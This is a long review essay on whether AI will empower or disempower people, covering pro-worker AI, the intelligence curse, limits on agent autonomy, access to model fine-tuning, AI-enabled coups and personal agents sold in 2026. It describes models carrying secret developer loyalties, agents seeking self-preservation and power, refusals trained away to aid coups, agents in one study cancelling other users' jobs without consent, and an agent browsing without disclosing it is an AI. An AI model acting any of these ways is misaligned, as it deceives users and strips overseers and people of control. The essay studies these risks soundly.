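Workers who do the last step that still needs a human have power over the firm, so the firm has a strong reason to automate that step. Acemoglu and his co-authors describe workers who earn more than they could elsewhere because their specialised knowledge is essential to a very profitable product. There is evidence that firms target these well-paid tasks for automation. A firm may do this even if it makes production less efficient. Suppose a product earns $100, split equally between workers and owners. An automated version that earns only $90 but pays workers $20 would leave the owners with $70, which is $20 more than before, even though total output is lower.

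Nottingham credits Trammell with a related point, which she calls sobering. As long as human wages are significant, someone can profit by automating the work. New tasks may therefore protect people only until the tasks become valuable enough to automate.

Brynjolfsson adds that automation is often the easiest project to choose. A researcher who copies a human ability knows it is possible because people already have it. A manager who automates one task can measure the result without redesigning the business. Training a model to assist people is harder. Douglas points out that it is easier to train a model to make users think it did what they wanted than to train it to ask them questions at the right moments, and that tests with real users are expensive. He would like benchmarks that score people and AI working together, so that developers have something to compete on.

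The economist Joshua Gans doubts that the goal is clear enough to pursue. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he writes that he shares the wish for technology that makes incomes more equal, but cannot tell from the paper by Acemoglu and his co-authors what pro-worker AI is. The paper's examples partly support him. It only tentatively describes as pro-worker a US patent office search tool that finds related inventions in seconds instead of hours. The tool makes examiners' expertise more valuable if they use the saved time to make deeper comparisons, but it may just save labour if they only do the same work faster.

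*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), published by AEI, an American think tank that generally favours free markets, goes further and doubts that governments can steer technology this way at all, since technology's effects depend on millions of business decisions. Acemoglu and his co-authors propose measures to influence those decisions, including changes to taxes and public spending. Their case does not require anyone to classify every tool correctly. But if firms profit from making workers replaceable, a modest subsidy for assistive tools may not change what firms do with the jobs that give workers the most power.

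### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) extend the argument from employers to governments. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think institutions treat people well largely because they need them. States build schools partly because educated citizens pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies did their engineers' laundry to keep them from leaving. If AI produces the revenue, these investments stop paying for themselves. Parents might still prefer a human teacher, for example, but the state would have no economic reason to fund the school.

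Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that affects many countries rich in oil or minerals. They expect it to be worse, because AI keeps improving while oil runs out, and because AI could do the work in the army and ministries that an oil state still needs people to do. They suggest that one sign of the curse taking hold would be a government depending on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes of all kinds supplied 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022.

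The historical evidence is mixed, because similar incentives have led to very different outcomes. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 and most people remained very poor.

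Drago and Laine argue that in Oman, one of the exceptions, rulers spent money on their people partly because they feared revolt, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear. Norway, another exception, escaped because it had a strong democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. They conclude that good institutions can protect people, but that few countries have them and building them takes time.

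The plan in *The Intelligence Curse* is to avert, diffuse and democratise. Averting means building defences against catastrophe, so that governments have less reason to take central control of AI. Democratising means strengthening institutions, partly with tools like those Forethought describes. Diffusing keeps people economically relevant. To do this, Drago and Laine want technology that lets people direct AI quickly and lets small firms add their local knowledge to it.

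They would also split agency so that no single system sets the goals, makes the plans and carries them out. The tenant with the leaking roof could choose the goal and approve each step while one AI system planned her claim and another drafted the letters.

Drago and Laine admit that relying on assistive AI would not work forever. They think systems that split agency between people and AI may eventually lose to agents that do everything, and that assistive AI could increase inequality by helping the most talented people most. They want to gain time for laws to change and for more people to own part of the AI economy. Eventually, each person would have agents that follow that person's values and earn an income. Owning agents gives people more power than living on benefits does, because owners can withhold their agents' work. But owners still have little power if other people's agents can do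 the same work for less.

Douglas also thinks it is worth extending the period in which AI is better than a person but the two together are better still. Experiments can test whether a person working with AI still does better than AI alone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the best way to make AI more helpful to people is probably to improve AI in general, which would also speed up the development of autonomous agents.

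### Holding back autonomy

AI researchers who favour assistive AI mainly worry about what an agent might do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to give an AI agent goals that rule out harmful behaviour. An agent with almost any goal may try to preserve itself and gain power, because both help it achieve that goal. Bengio and his colleagues would avoid building agents with superhuman general ability. The dangers are smaller if an agent knows only one field, can take only a few kinds of action or can plan only a short way ahead.

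Their alternative is Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would propose theories that fit the data and estimate how likely each is to be true. Another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If someone asked whether a new drug damages the liver, the system might give a 12% chance and explain why. It would have no goal that depended on the drug's success or failure. A forecast can still change events, for example if a predicted election result affects how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system make some predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist.

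Scientist AI could help human researchers, including those trying to build safer and more intelligent AI. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose a bank's agent is about to make a large payment, and the bank has set a 1% limit on the risk of serious harm. If Scientist AI estimates the risk at 4%, it blocks the payment. The bank still has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, so the people who set the limit hold a good deal of power.

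The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar distinction in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would prevent AI systems from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of them. A self-driving car would probably be allowed, because it acts on its own but can only drive. So would a broadly knowledgeable adviser that cannot act without a person.

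Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to a more specific ability, and do so even for systems of ordinary intelligence. They would avoid agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Their scale of autonomy has five levels, which the tenant's AI system can illustrate:

1. It writes text when she asks, and has no effect on what happens next.
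2. It decides whether her message goes to the repairs office or the rent office.
3. It chooses which form to use and what to put in it.
4. It decides what to do next and when to stop, using functions that people have written.
5. It writes and runs new programs of its own.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and earlier research, and concluded that risks to people increase as users hand over more control. A wrong fact that might spoil a letter at the lowest level of autonomy can cause a series of wrong actions at higher levels. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. The boundary between these and fully autonomous systems is already hard to apply. Some coding agents write and run programs alone, which puts them at the highest level of autonomy. But they may do so on an isolated machine and leave a developer to approve the result, so they arguably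 stay within limits set in advance.

A rule against autonomy can conflict with the economists' test. A system that only answers questions may still replace the people who used to answer them. For example, if Scientist AI diagnosed diseases better than doctors, it could make their expertise less valuable without taking any action. Autonomy can also give a person more power. Mitchell and her co-authors mention an agent that helps a blind person use busy staircases, and that agent would be little help if it needed approval for every action.

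### Why tools tend to become agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by Gwern Branwen, makes the best-known objection to limiting AI autonomy. It argues that agents beat tools because they don't have to wait for a person. For example, a trading program that asks permission for each trade will lose to one that doesn't. The essay also argues that agency makes AI more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to examine and which calculations to run can learn more efficiently. Developers therefore have a reason to add agency even when they set out to build a tool.

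Suppose an AI system handles insurance claims, and a person earning $36 an hour spends five minutes checking each one, at a cost of $3. An error costs $100 if nobody catches it, and the person catches them all. If the system gets 10% of claims wrong, checking saves an average of $10 a claim, so it is worth the $3. Once the error rate falls below 3%, the firm saves money by letting the system act alone. If customers bear half the cost of each error, the firm will stop checking once the rate falls below 6%.

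Acemoglu and his co-authors rely on the part of this example where the error rate is high. They argue that automation has to work almost perfectly, while an assistant can be useful even if it is often wrong, because an expert can ignore bad advice. This is a good reason to expect assistive AI to do well for a time, especially in work where mistakes have serious consequences, but the argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable.

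The evidence from software partly supports Branwen. Early in 2026, roughly a quarter of projects on GitHub showed signs of coding agents. By the end of the year, agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and companies were selling personal agents to ordinary subscribers. In April 2025, Drago and Laine had cited the success of Cursor, a coding tool that kept the programmer in charge, as a sign that assistive AI could compete. But Demirer and his co-authors list Cursor's agents among those that can work alone on GitHub.

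But most of the measured gain came from tools that people supervised. Autocomplete and supervised agents together raised commits to 2.4 times the original level, and agents working alone then raised them only to 2.8 times. The unsupervised agents were newer, so this may have changed since the study.

A Scientist AI guardrail would make the two groups' disagreement clear. If it could check an insurance claim for ten cents, the firm would have a safe agent and no reason to keep the person who costs $3. That would solve much of the AI researchers' problem, but it would remove the last human step, which the economists want to keep. Making the firm pay for every error would not give it a reason to rehire that person. A law would have to require the human check even though it no longer saved the firm money, and the law would have to apply to the firm's competitors too.

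## The case that access and control matter more than the kind of capability

A firm that automates the last step that people still do gains power over its workers because it controls the AI and they don't. If the workers controlled an equally good system, the same capability might strengthen them instead. Some AI safety researchers therefore care more about who can use the strongest models and who can adjust their goals than about which capabilities arrive first.

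*The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) turns this idea into three proposals. Greenblatt wrote the post in about an hour and a half, for people more worried about these problems than he is. He doubts that all humans would lose power because their work had become worthless, but finds it quite plausible that a small group would end up with much of the power. His own work focuses on misaligned AI, which he considers a bigger danger.

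### Greenblatt's three proposals

The company that trains a model usually decides how it behaves. Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outsiders change that behaviour through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Outsiders would be able to adjust all of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and attach probes that read its internal states, rather than only write instructions for it. Inspectors could check that each company provided this access properly. A more robust version would make companies give their weights to several secure third parties, which would provide the access themselves.

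The tenant with the leaking roof might not trust any AI company to take her side. Under this rule, a tenants' union could fine-tune the strongest model to put tenants first and offer it to members. Other providers would compete with the union over whose version served its users most faithfully. Greenblatt compares this to telecoms, where one company can own the network while others sell services on it.

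Greenblatt hopes the rule would spread power as publishing the weights would, but without the security risks. AI companies could earn roughly as much as before, so they would have less reason to resist. Something would still have to stop people from using a customised model to make bioweapons, and whoever decides what counts as misuse can cut off customers. He therefore wants companies to follow a fixed misuse standard and otherwise sell access as a commodity. At a minimum, he wants their process for banning users to be transparent.

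A commenter objected that AI companies get their power from profits and from having better models than the public, and that fine-tuning changes neither. Another replied that businesses selling fine-tuned versions might capture some of the profits. AI companies would then earn less than Greenblatt suggests and would probably resist more. To narrow the gap in quality, Greenblatt separately proposes pressing companies to release new models more often, so that the public's models are not far behind the ones companies use internally.

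Greenblatt also wants every person to have an AI representative. It would invest their savings as competitively as large investors do, and warn them if the shareholders of a company they part-owned were losing control of it, or if voters were losing control of a democracy. It would also tell them when they seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards, unless they had asked it not to. He thinks most of the problem would be solved if everyone had a good representative before losing much power.

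The last proposal is to make the public more aware of what AI can do, through demonstrations, frequent releases and more openness from companies. People who see what is coming can demand the other two measures and negotiate while they still have power. Greenblatt thinks AI may improve too quickly for this to help much. Awareness would be more useful if change took many years, as people who worry about gradual disempowerment tend to expect.

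Greenblatt ranks these proposals above making people more productive because he thinks extra effort would make more difference there. Businesses already have huge incentives to make workers who use AI more productive, so more funding would add little, and he doubts that people will keep adding value for long. AI companies, however, don't profit from letting a tenants' union, for example, change whom their models are loyal to. Greenblatt agrees with Douglas that AI for contracts and coordination would be good, but thinks it is hard to advance now. He also favours redistributing wealth, though he expects work on it today to achieve less. He is more doubtful about open-source models, which he thinks would struggle to compete with big companies' models and would be dangerous if they succeeded.

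### Coups and secret loyalties

Access also matters because a small group could use AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that coup plotters may need hardly anyone's help if AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are personally loyal to him. A few people at an AI company could keep its best systems for strategy, hacking and weapons design to themselves. Developers could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that armies and ministries later adopt, and those systems could pass the loyalties on to the models they help build. In a comment on Greenblatt's post, Laine called an AI-enabled coup the most sudden and dramatic way the incentives behind the intelligence curse could play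 out.

This complicates the idea that AI should be loyal to its user, because a general is also a user. A system that obeys the general completely will surround the parliament when told to. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to refuse to help with coups and want military systems to follow the law, whoever gives the orders. Such limits would restrict an ordinary user very little. The tenant's representative could still argue her claim as hard as the law allows, even if the result left the landlord's other tenants with less.

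A secret loyalty is harder to guard against because the user can't see it. Suppose ten million people ask their AI representatives whether to support a new tax on AI companies, and every representative slants its advice slightly towards its developer's interests. If the slant changes the minds of 3% of these people, the developer has swayed 300,000 people, each of whom received advice that looked reasonable. Davidson and his co-authors recommend checking models for hidden loyalties. Fine-tuning might remove a loyalty that nobody had noticed, but relying on this would be risky if the developer had designed the loyalty to survive fine-tuning.

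Compulsory fine-tuning could also make a coup easier, because the same access that lets a union make a model loyal to tenants could let a would-be dictator train away the model's refusal to help. Greenblatt's safeguard against bioweapons would therefore need to cover seizures of power too, which are harder to define. A request for help making a deadly virus is fairly easy to recognise, but a request for a plan to reorganise the army's command might be routine or might be part of a coup.

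### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered Greenblatt within days. The paper had recommended AI delegates, and Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, still expects them to help at the margin. But he points out that others will have them too. He asks readers to imagine that people hold 60% of the world's agency, firms 20% and states 20%. The effect of giving people AI delegates then depends on whether firms and states also get them, and on how good theirs are.

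The table starts from Kulveit's split. The increases are invented.

| Effect of representatives | People | Firms | States | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has one | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% |
| Only people get them, and their agency doubles | 120 | 20 | 20 | 75% |
| Everyone's agency doubles | 120 | 40 | 40 | 60% |
| People's agency doubles, while that of firms and states grows fivefold | 120 | 100 | 100 | 37.5% |

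Kulveit thinks it would be strange to expect a future in which ordinary people have loyal AI but the American government and the leading AI companies don't. He expects the strength of loyal AI to vary once everyone has it, because anyone can buy more computing power for their AI representative. There might be a minimum standard for every citizen, but firms and states could go far above it. In the last row of the table, people can do twice as much as before but have lost most of their advantage.

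Large companies can already hire better lawyers than their customers can. Kulveit argues that AI makes this gap worse because both sides currently think with human brains, so somebody who sues a big company can sometimes outsmart the people on the other side. If the customer has a cheap model and the company runs the best one available for as long as it likes, he expects the customer to lose. He admits this is not certain and would like a theory of how differences in intelligence affect the bargains people can reach.

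Firms may also gain more than people do from the same technology. Kulveit would bet that it is "easier to upload Google, than to upload you". A company's knowledge is spread over many employees, who lose information as they pass it on and have trouble coordinating decisions. AI could do much of that work without those losses. A person's brain doesn't have this problem because it is already good at running that one person.

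His last argument would apply even if all representatives were equally intelligent. The landlord with four thousand flats could run four thousand agents that share every file and follow one plan. The tenants' agents would serve people who want different things, such as repairs, a lower rent or a quiet exit from the lease. Suppose everyone's agency doubles, as in the third row of the table, but people's agents spend half their effort against one another. Only 60 of people's 120 would then count, so their effective share would fall to 43%.

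One commenter on Kulveit's post objected that where users share values, their AI representatives could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. Another asked why companies would do things catastrophic for their own shareholders. This is a good question, because Kulveit counts firms separately from people, even though people own firms. If AI representatives helped shareholders control managers, as Greenblatt hopes, some of the firms' 20% would really belong to people. It would belong mainly to large shareholders, though, and the tenant may own no shares.

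Kulveit concludes that technology alone is not enough and that people need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. One commenter described a version in which the government would give each citizen an equally powerful representative, which the citizen could adjust to their own values. The representatives would debate under fixed rules in a kind of giant parliament. The commenter thinks this would require a ban on stronger private representatives. That would deal with the inequality in the table, but the government would then run the system that citizens need to hold it to account.

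### What people have to bargain with

A good negotiator can do little for someone with nothing to offer. In the ten-step product example, AI can do the last step for $2, so even a perfect negotiator could get the worker no more than $2 for it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked what an AI representative could do, other than organise a march on the data centres, for a labourer whom robots far outperform.

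The commenter also thinks good AI representatives would come too late to help workers. As long as AI's usefulness depends on the user's skill, companies and governments will win, because they employ skilled people to use it full-time, while a tired worker has perhaps an hour in the evening. Once AI is so good that the user's skill stops mattering, it can also do the worker's job, so the worker loses their bargaining power just before getting an excellent representative to protect it.

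Somebody would also have to pay for the representatives of people with no income, and could interfere with them. For example, a government could impose the reasonable-sounding rule that every representative must obey the law before its user, then rewrite the law to give itself complete control.

Another commenter answered that this treats everyone with power as a single group. Even a president with powerful allies has to win support from factions inside and outside his party. Some groups would try to corrupt a system of AI representatives, while others would defend it for reasons of their own. If several groups had powerful models, no single one could easily dismantle the system.

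Suppose two parties compete for 100 voters and each can count on 45. The remaining ten have no jobs and nothing to sell, but each party needs six of them to win. Representatives that helped those ten vote together could get them a good deal, perhaps a guaranteed income or a share in AI companies. The ten have this power because the parties are competing and votes decide who governs. If one party could use AI police to stay in office, it would no longer need the six votes.

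Greenblatt's proposal is therefore more convincing for people who still have votes, savings or jobs, and who use their representatives to secure rights that will outlast the jobs. He asks for representatives early for roughly this reason, though he is unsure whether good ones will exist before much of the loss has happened.

### Experiments with agents for different people

Kulveit thinks anyone with high hopes for AI representatives should be extremely curious about how AIs of different strengths bargain with each other. His research group, ACS, tried to study this but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested part of the question by having language models negotiate over consumer products for buyers and sellers. Users got significantly different deals depending on which model represented them, and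 some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. This supports Kulveit's view that a weaker agent can cost its user money, but losing a few dollars on a purchase is very different from losing influence over a government.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) adds evidence about coordination by comparing a single agent that served a whole group with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The study used up to five recent models and 77 scenarios, and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. Users always wanted more from a shared resource than it could provide. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget. In another, patients needed urgent appointments at a clinic that was already full, so each booking displaced someone else. The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5, with teams whose agents could message each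 other.

| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Value of changes included, compared with the best possible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

The fourth setting was a group food order or booking in which one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did. The main problem seems to have been timing. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view in only 47–67% of those runs. In most runs, at least one agent also made a change that went against the request,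 such as removing an item the user had asked for.

When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so the group as a whole gained while some users lost control of their own work.

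Being able to message each other did not always help the agents. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that had only the calendar and shared patient notes succeeded in 81.0% of comparable runs, while teams that could also send messages succeeded in 69.5%.

Paliskara and colleagues found ways to fix many of these failures. Three instructions to the clinic's agents, including one to book each patient before ending the call, raised Opus 5's success rate to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. They also reran group orders that had failed. When they blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of Opus 5's failed orders succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they changed nothing. A lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first helped teams share the computing budget, and teams of four and eight then did better than a single agent.

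These results partly support Kulveit. A landlord can give one agent all the facts about four thousand flats, while the tenants' separate agents have to find each other and agree. Most of the successful fixes set shared rules or put somebody in charge, which fits his argument that people need institutions as well as representatives. But the study measured how well the group did, not how much power its members had. A single agent serving 16 researchers has to decide whose jobs to drop, and whoever writes its instructions has power over all 16. The study also compared teams built on the same model, so it did not test what happens when one side has a stronger agent.

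### The personal agents on sale in late 2026

Companies now sell something close to an AI representative. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe Dots, introduced in September, as agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computers. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do without asking. It can browse the web, send emails and buy things. At first, only people paying at least $100 a month could use Dots. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI opened them in December to $20 subscribers and to users in Britain and much of Europe.

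Kulveit worries about unequal representatives, and prices affect how unequal they are. Dots use so much computing power that OpenAI began sending some tasks to cheaper models before it could offer Dots more widely. According to Forlini, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol, a newer model, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. This makes good agents affordable for more people. But OpenAI also sells a $500 plan with more usage and a faster version of Astra for work and coding, so a landlord can already buy more help than most tenants can.

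A dot's user does not have the final say over it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of developers who build on the model, then those of users. Users can change defaults such as tone, but they can't override the hard rules, most of which forbid things like helping with serious violence. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits OpenAI to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. If OpenAI keeps that promise, most users will rarely notice its higher rank. But OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and the tenant has no practical way to check whether her dot does.

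Meta launched its rival agent, Muse, in September 2026. It is free for most of what people need, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), and can fill in forms and negotiate for users. Users choose which apps it can reach and can see a record of everything it has done. A second agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. It can allow an action, block it or ask the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start approving without looking, so Muse asks mainly about sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

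Those controls protect the user from many mistakes, but Meta still decides how Muse searches. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes an instruction file that another outlet, State of Brand, had reported. Under those instructions, Muse checks at most three web stores per request and favours well-known sellers. Users can pay within the chat only for items in Meta's own catalogue. Suppose the tenant asks Muse for a cheap dehumidifier, and the lowest price is $90 at a small shop that Muse doesn't check. She could approve a $110 purchase without learning about the cheaper option.

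Advertising gives Meta another interest in what she buys. Meta says Muse doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems, but it told the technology site Engadget (*Meta reveals its AI agent*) that shopping through Muse could "indirectly" influence the ads people see. Azhar (2026) points out in *Your agent, whose interests?* that if such assistants work, they will stand between people and everything they buy. A slightly biased agent could then be worth a great deal to its owner, even if each user lost very little. Greenblatt's fine-tuning rule would let another provider offer a version of the model without Meta's shopping instructions.

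The rule would not make shops deal with that version. Loosemore (2026), in *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?*, reports that Amazon has blocked Muse, saying publicly that Muse is not open about being an agent. When a friend of Loosemore's asked Muse to look up bin collection days on a website Loosemore had built, it browsed the site like a human visitor and did not identify itself. Amazon's complaint may be fair, but a shop that can block agents can also block those best at finding lower prices elsewhere. People can benefit from a loyal representative only if the firms it deals with let it in.

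## The case that general progress overwhelms any sorting

The proposals so far assume that people can influence which uses of AI arrive first, or who gets them. Sceptics think these choices matter much less than progress in general capabilities, such as planning and reasoning, which improve performance on most tasks. A model that reasons better is a better mediator and assistant, but it is also better at replacing the person it assists. If the sceptics are right, sorting capabilities by their effect on power would achieve little, because the most important advances would improve both the uses that give people power and the uses that take it away.

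### The exchange between Greenblatt and Douglas

Douglas's project list called for more AI that complements people. In the comments, Greenblatt objected that he expected full automation to come quickly either way. He thought complementary AI would at best delay it a little or make people more productive for a short time beforehand, and he didn't see why that would help.

Douglas agreed that full automation is the likely default, but gave four reasons to work on complementary AI anyway. His main reason is that the period when a human-AI team still beats AI alone is "a particularly crucial window for doing useful things". For example, a legislature in that period could write better laws than any before it, and its members would still affect the result. He wants to make such teams effective sooner and to delay the point at which the person adds nothing.

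He also suspects that many developers build fully general agents because they are an easy and natural target. If developers knew what else to build, some might put less effort into replacing workers. His other two reasons are that work on human-AI teams would produce more examples of healthy interaction, which might help make later systems friendlier, and that it would draw attention to AI's effects on people, which he thinks the focus on autonomous agents leads researchers to neglect. He guesses that companies wouldn't build tests of whether a model is emotionally healthy for its users, but would take easy steps to score well if somebody else built them.

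Greenblatt himself favours a similar approach to misaligned AI: getting more useful work out of models while they are still too weak to subvert safety measures. But he thought gradual disempowerment would continue almost as strongly in a world of productive human-AI teams if AI companies kept much of the control and the gains didn't spread. He also doubted that work on assistants would delay autonomous agents, because the best way to help people is probably to improve general capabilities, and a successful assistant attracts investment to AI as a whole. He thought the reasons about users made sense in principle but were weak in practice.

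Douglas conceded that better human-AI teams make the problem worse in some ways, though he guessed that they are "basically necessary for a solution". He also accepted that Greenblatt might be right about investment. He still thought the eventual form of advanced AI was easier to influence than Greenblatt believed.

The dispute depends on whether better tools increase people's effectiveness enough to make up for shortening the window. Suppose, for illustration, that the window would last 24 months and the tools make people 20% more effective throughout it. If the tools also attract investment that ends the window two months early, people get 22 months at the higher rate, which equals 26.4 months at the old one. They still get more done unless the window shrinks by more than four months. But, as with tools for bargaining, the extra work protects people only if they use it to secure rights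 that outlast the window, and not just to sell more insurance.

### The value of rare cases

Another commenter on Douglas's list gave a commercial reason to expect full automation. He argued that much of AI's value comes from replacing people, and that automating 90% of tasks captures almost none of that value because a "long tail" of rare cases still needs a person.

Suppose a delivery van meets 50 awkward situations in a shift, such as a blocked road or a police officer directing traffic. Software that handles each one correctly 90% of the time would complete about one shift in 200 without help. At 99% it would complete about 60% of shifts, and at 99.9% about 95%. The firm can't tell in advance which shifts will go wrong, so it has to pay a driver for all of them. It saves the driver's wages only once failures are rare enough to tolerate, so the last small improvement is worth more to the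 firm than all the earlier ones.

Needing a person to do part of the work also limits how far a business can grow. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare two ways to clean rooms. A vacuum cleaner helps, but somebody still has to use it in each room. If a robot can do the whole job, a company can build a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy.

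The claim about 90% is too strong as a general rule. In the earlier example of a product made in ten one-hour steps, automating nine steps saves nine hours, and automating the tenth saves only one more. Partial automation is valuable when people can do the remaining part separately, but nearly worthless when they have to stand by in case something goes wrong. If the van driver could take over from an office, one driver might look after ten vans.

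Software development seems to fall in between, since Demirer and his co-authors found a much larger rise in code than in published releases. Firms therefore have a strong reason to automate the later stages too. But rare cases are also hard to automate, so they might keep people employed longer than the commenter's argument suggests.

### What the market would have built anyway

Greenblatt gave assistants lower priority because businesses already pay for them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several reasons extra funding might then change very little. Companies may have already taken the best opportunities, or may cut their own spending once somebody else does the work. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on an assistant for nurses, and a company then drops a similar product on which it would have spent $8 million. The foundation has added only $2 million of work. Later, AI may become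 so good at writing software that anyone can reproduce the assistant cheaply. A change in the underlying technology could also make the assistant obsolete, as deep learning did with earlier translation software.

But the market might take a year or two to adjust, and a temporary lead can be enough if it comes at a crucial time. An early gain may also last if it makes further gains easier. Besides unprofitable tools, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing work that AI will be slow to automate, such as anything that needs human input or biological experiments. High-quality datasets will probably stay useful longer than software built around one model.

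This objection weakens the economists' plan more than Forethought's. Hospitals will pay for a tool that makes nurses more productive, but few government agencies will pay for one that catches them misleading the public.

### Whether anyone can choose

Barnett and colleagues go further and argue that nobody really chooses the direction of technology. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people decide. They reason that each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and that once those exist somebody soon makes the next one.

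Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Societies converge too. The Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for over 10,000 years, but both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies. AI seems to fit the pattern. Barnett and his co-authors estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

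Proponents of this view also answer the usual counterexamples. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning is a harder case, but it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, so people have had little reason to break the ban. AI offers large advantages quickly and in almost every kind of work. Any country that refused it would fall behind, and firms that kept people in the process would lose to firms that didn't.

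Barnett and his co-authors welcome this, because they expect full automation to bring abundance and cures that greatly extend life. They have a commercial interest in persuading readers, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to join their company.

The essay's historical examples are good evidence that useful inventions arrive sooner or later, but weaker evidence about who controls them. Bell got the telephone patent instead of Gray partly because of the order in which a clerk recorded their same-day filings. The Aztecs and the Spanish may have been on similar paths, but the Spanish had steel and guns first, which helped them conquer the Aztecs. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many others could build them. The essay also acknowledges that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and in the DNA screening example a short delay was enough.

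*Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) rejects total determinism and argues that differential technological development is achievable. *human agency at stake* discusses another reply to Mechanize, which holds that history can be determined and still depend on contingent events, so that technological paths diverge. Kulveit objects that Mechanize's essay ignores how humanity's ability to act together might change. He admits that humanity isn't very coordinated now, but thinks it is becoming more so. He also thinks a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its path. Better tools for bargaining and collective decisions might help humanity reach that point, but building them in time would itself require some coordination, unless a few funders could do it alone.

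Path dependence can let small groups have large effects. Developers build on whatever already works, so an approach that gets an early lead attracts more people and improves faster. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't think the winner is always inevitable. They think money probably does the most good when it funds a serious trial of a promising new approach, and less when it supports one that would have succeeded by now if it were going to.

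Douglas's suspicion that agents are merely the easy target supports the same conclusion. Developers can build a chat window, an editing tool or an agent with a bank account on the same language model. Which design others copy may depend on what a few people happened to build and which tests their colleagues admire. If so, the race to build autonomous agents is partly a result of culture and chance, and a good interface could change it. But Cursor, Douglas's example of a good interface, later added agents that work alone, so a popular design may keep people involved for only a few years.

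### Waiting until the problem appears

Even if people can change the order in which AI capabilities arrive, they may not need to start now. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's work on coups, argues this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper. It may be too late to stop an AI takeover or a coup by the time it becomes obvious, and whoever is behind it will resist. Gradual disempowerment would give people time to see what was going wrong and respond, with help from much better AI than they have today. He concludes that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

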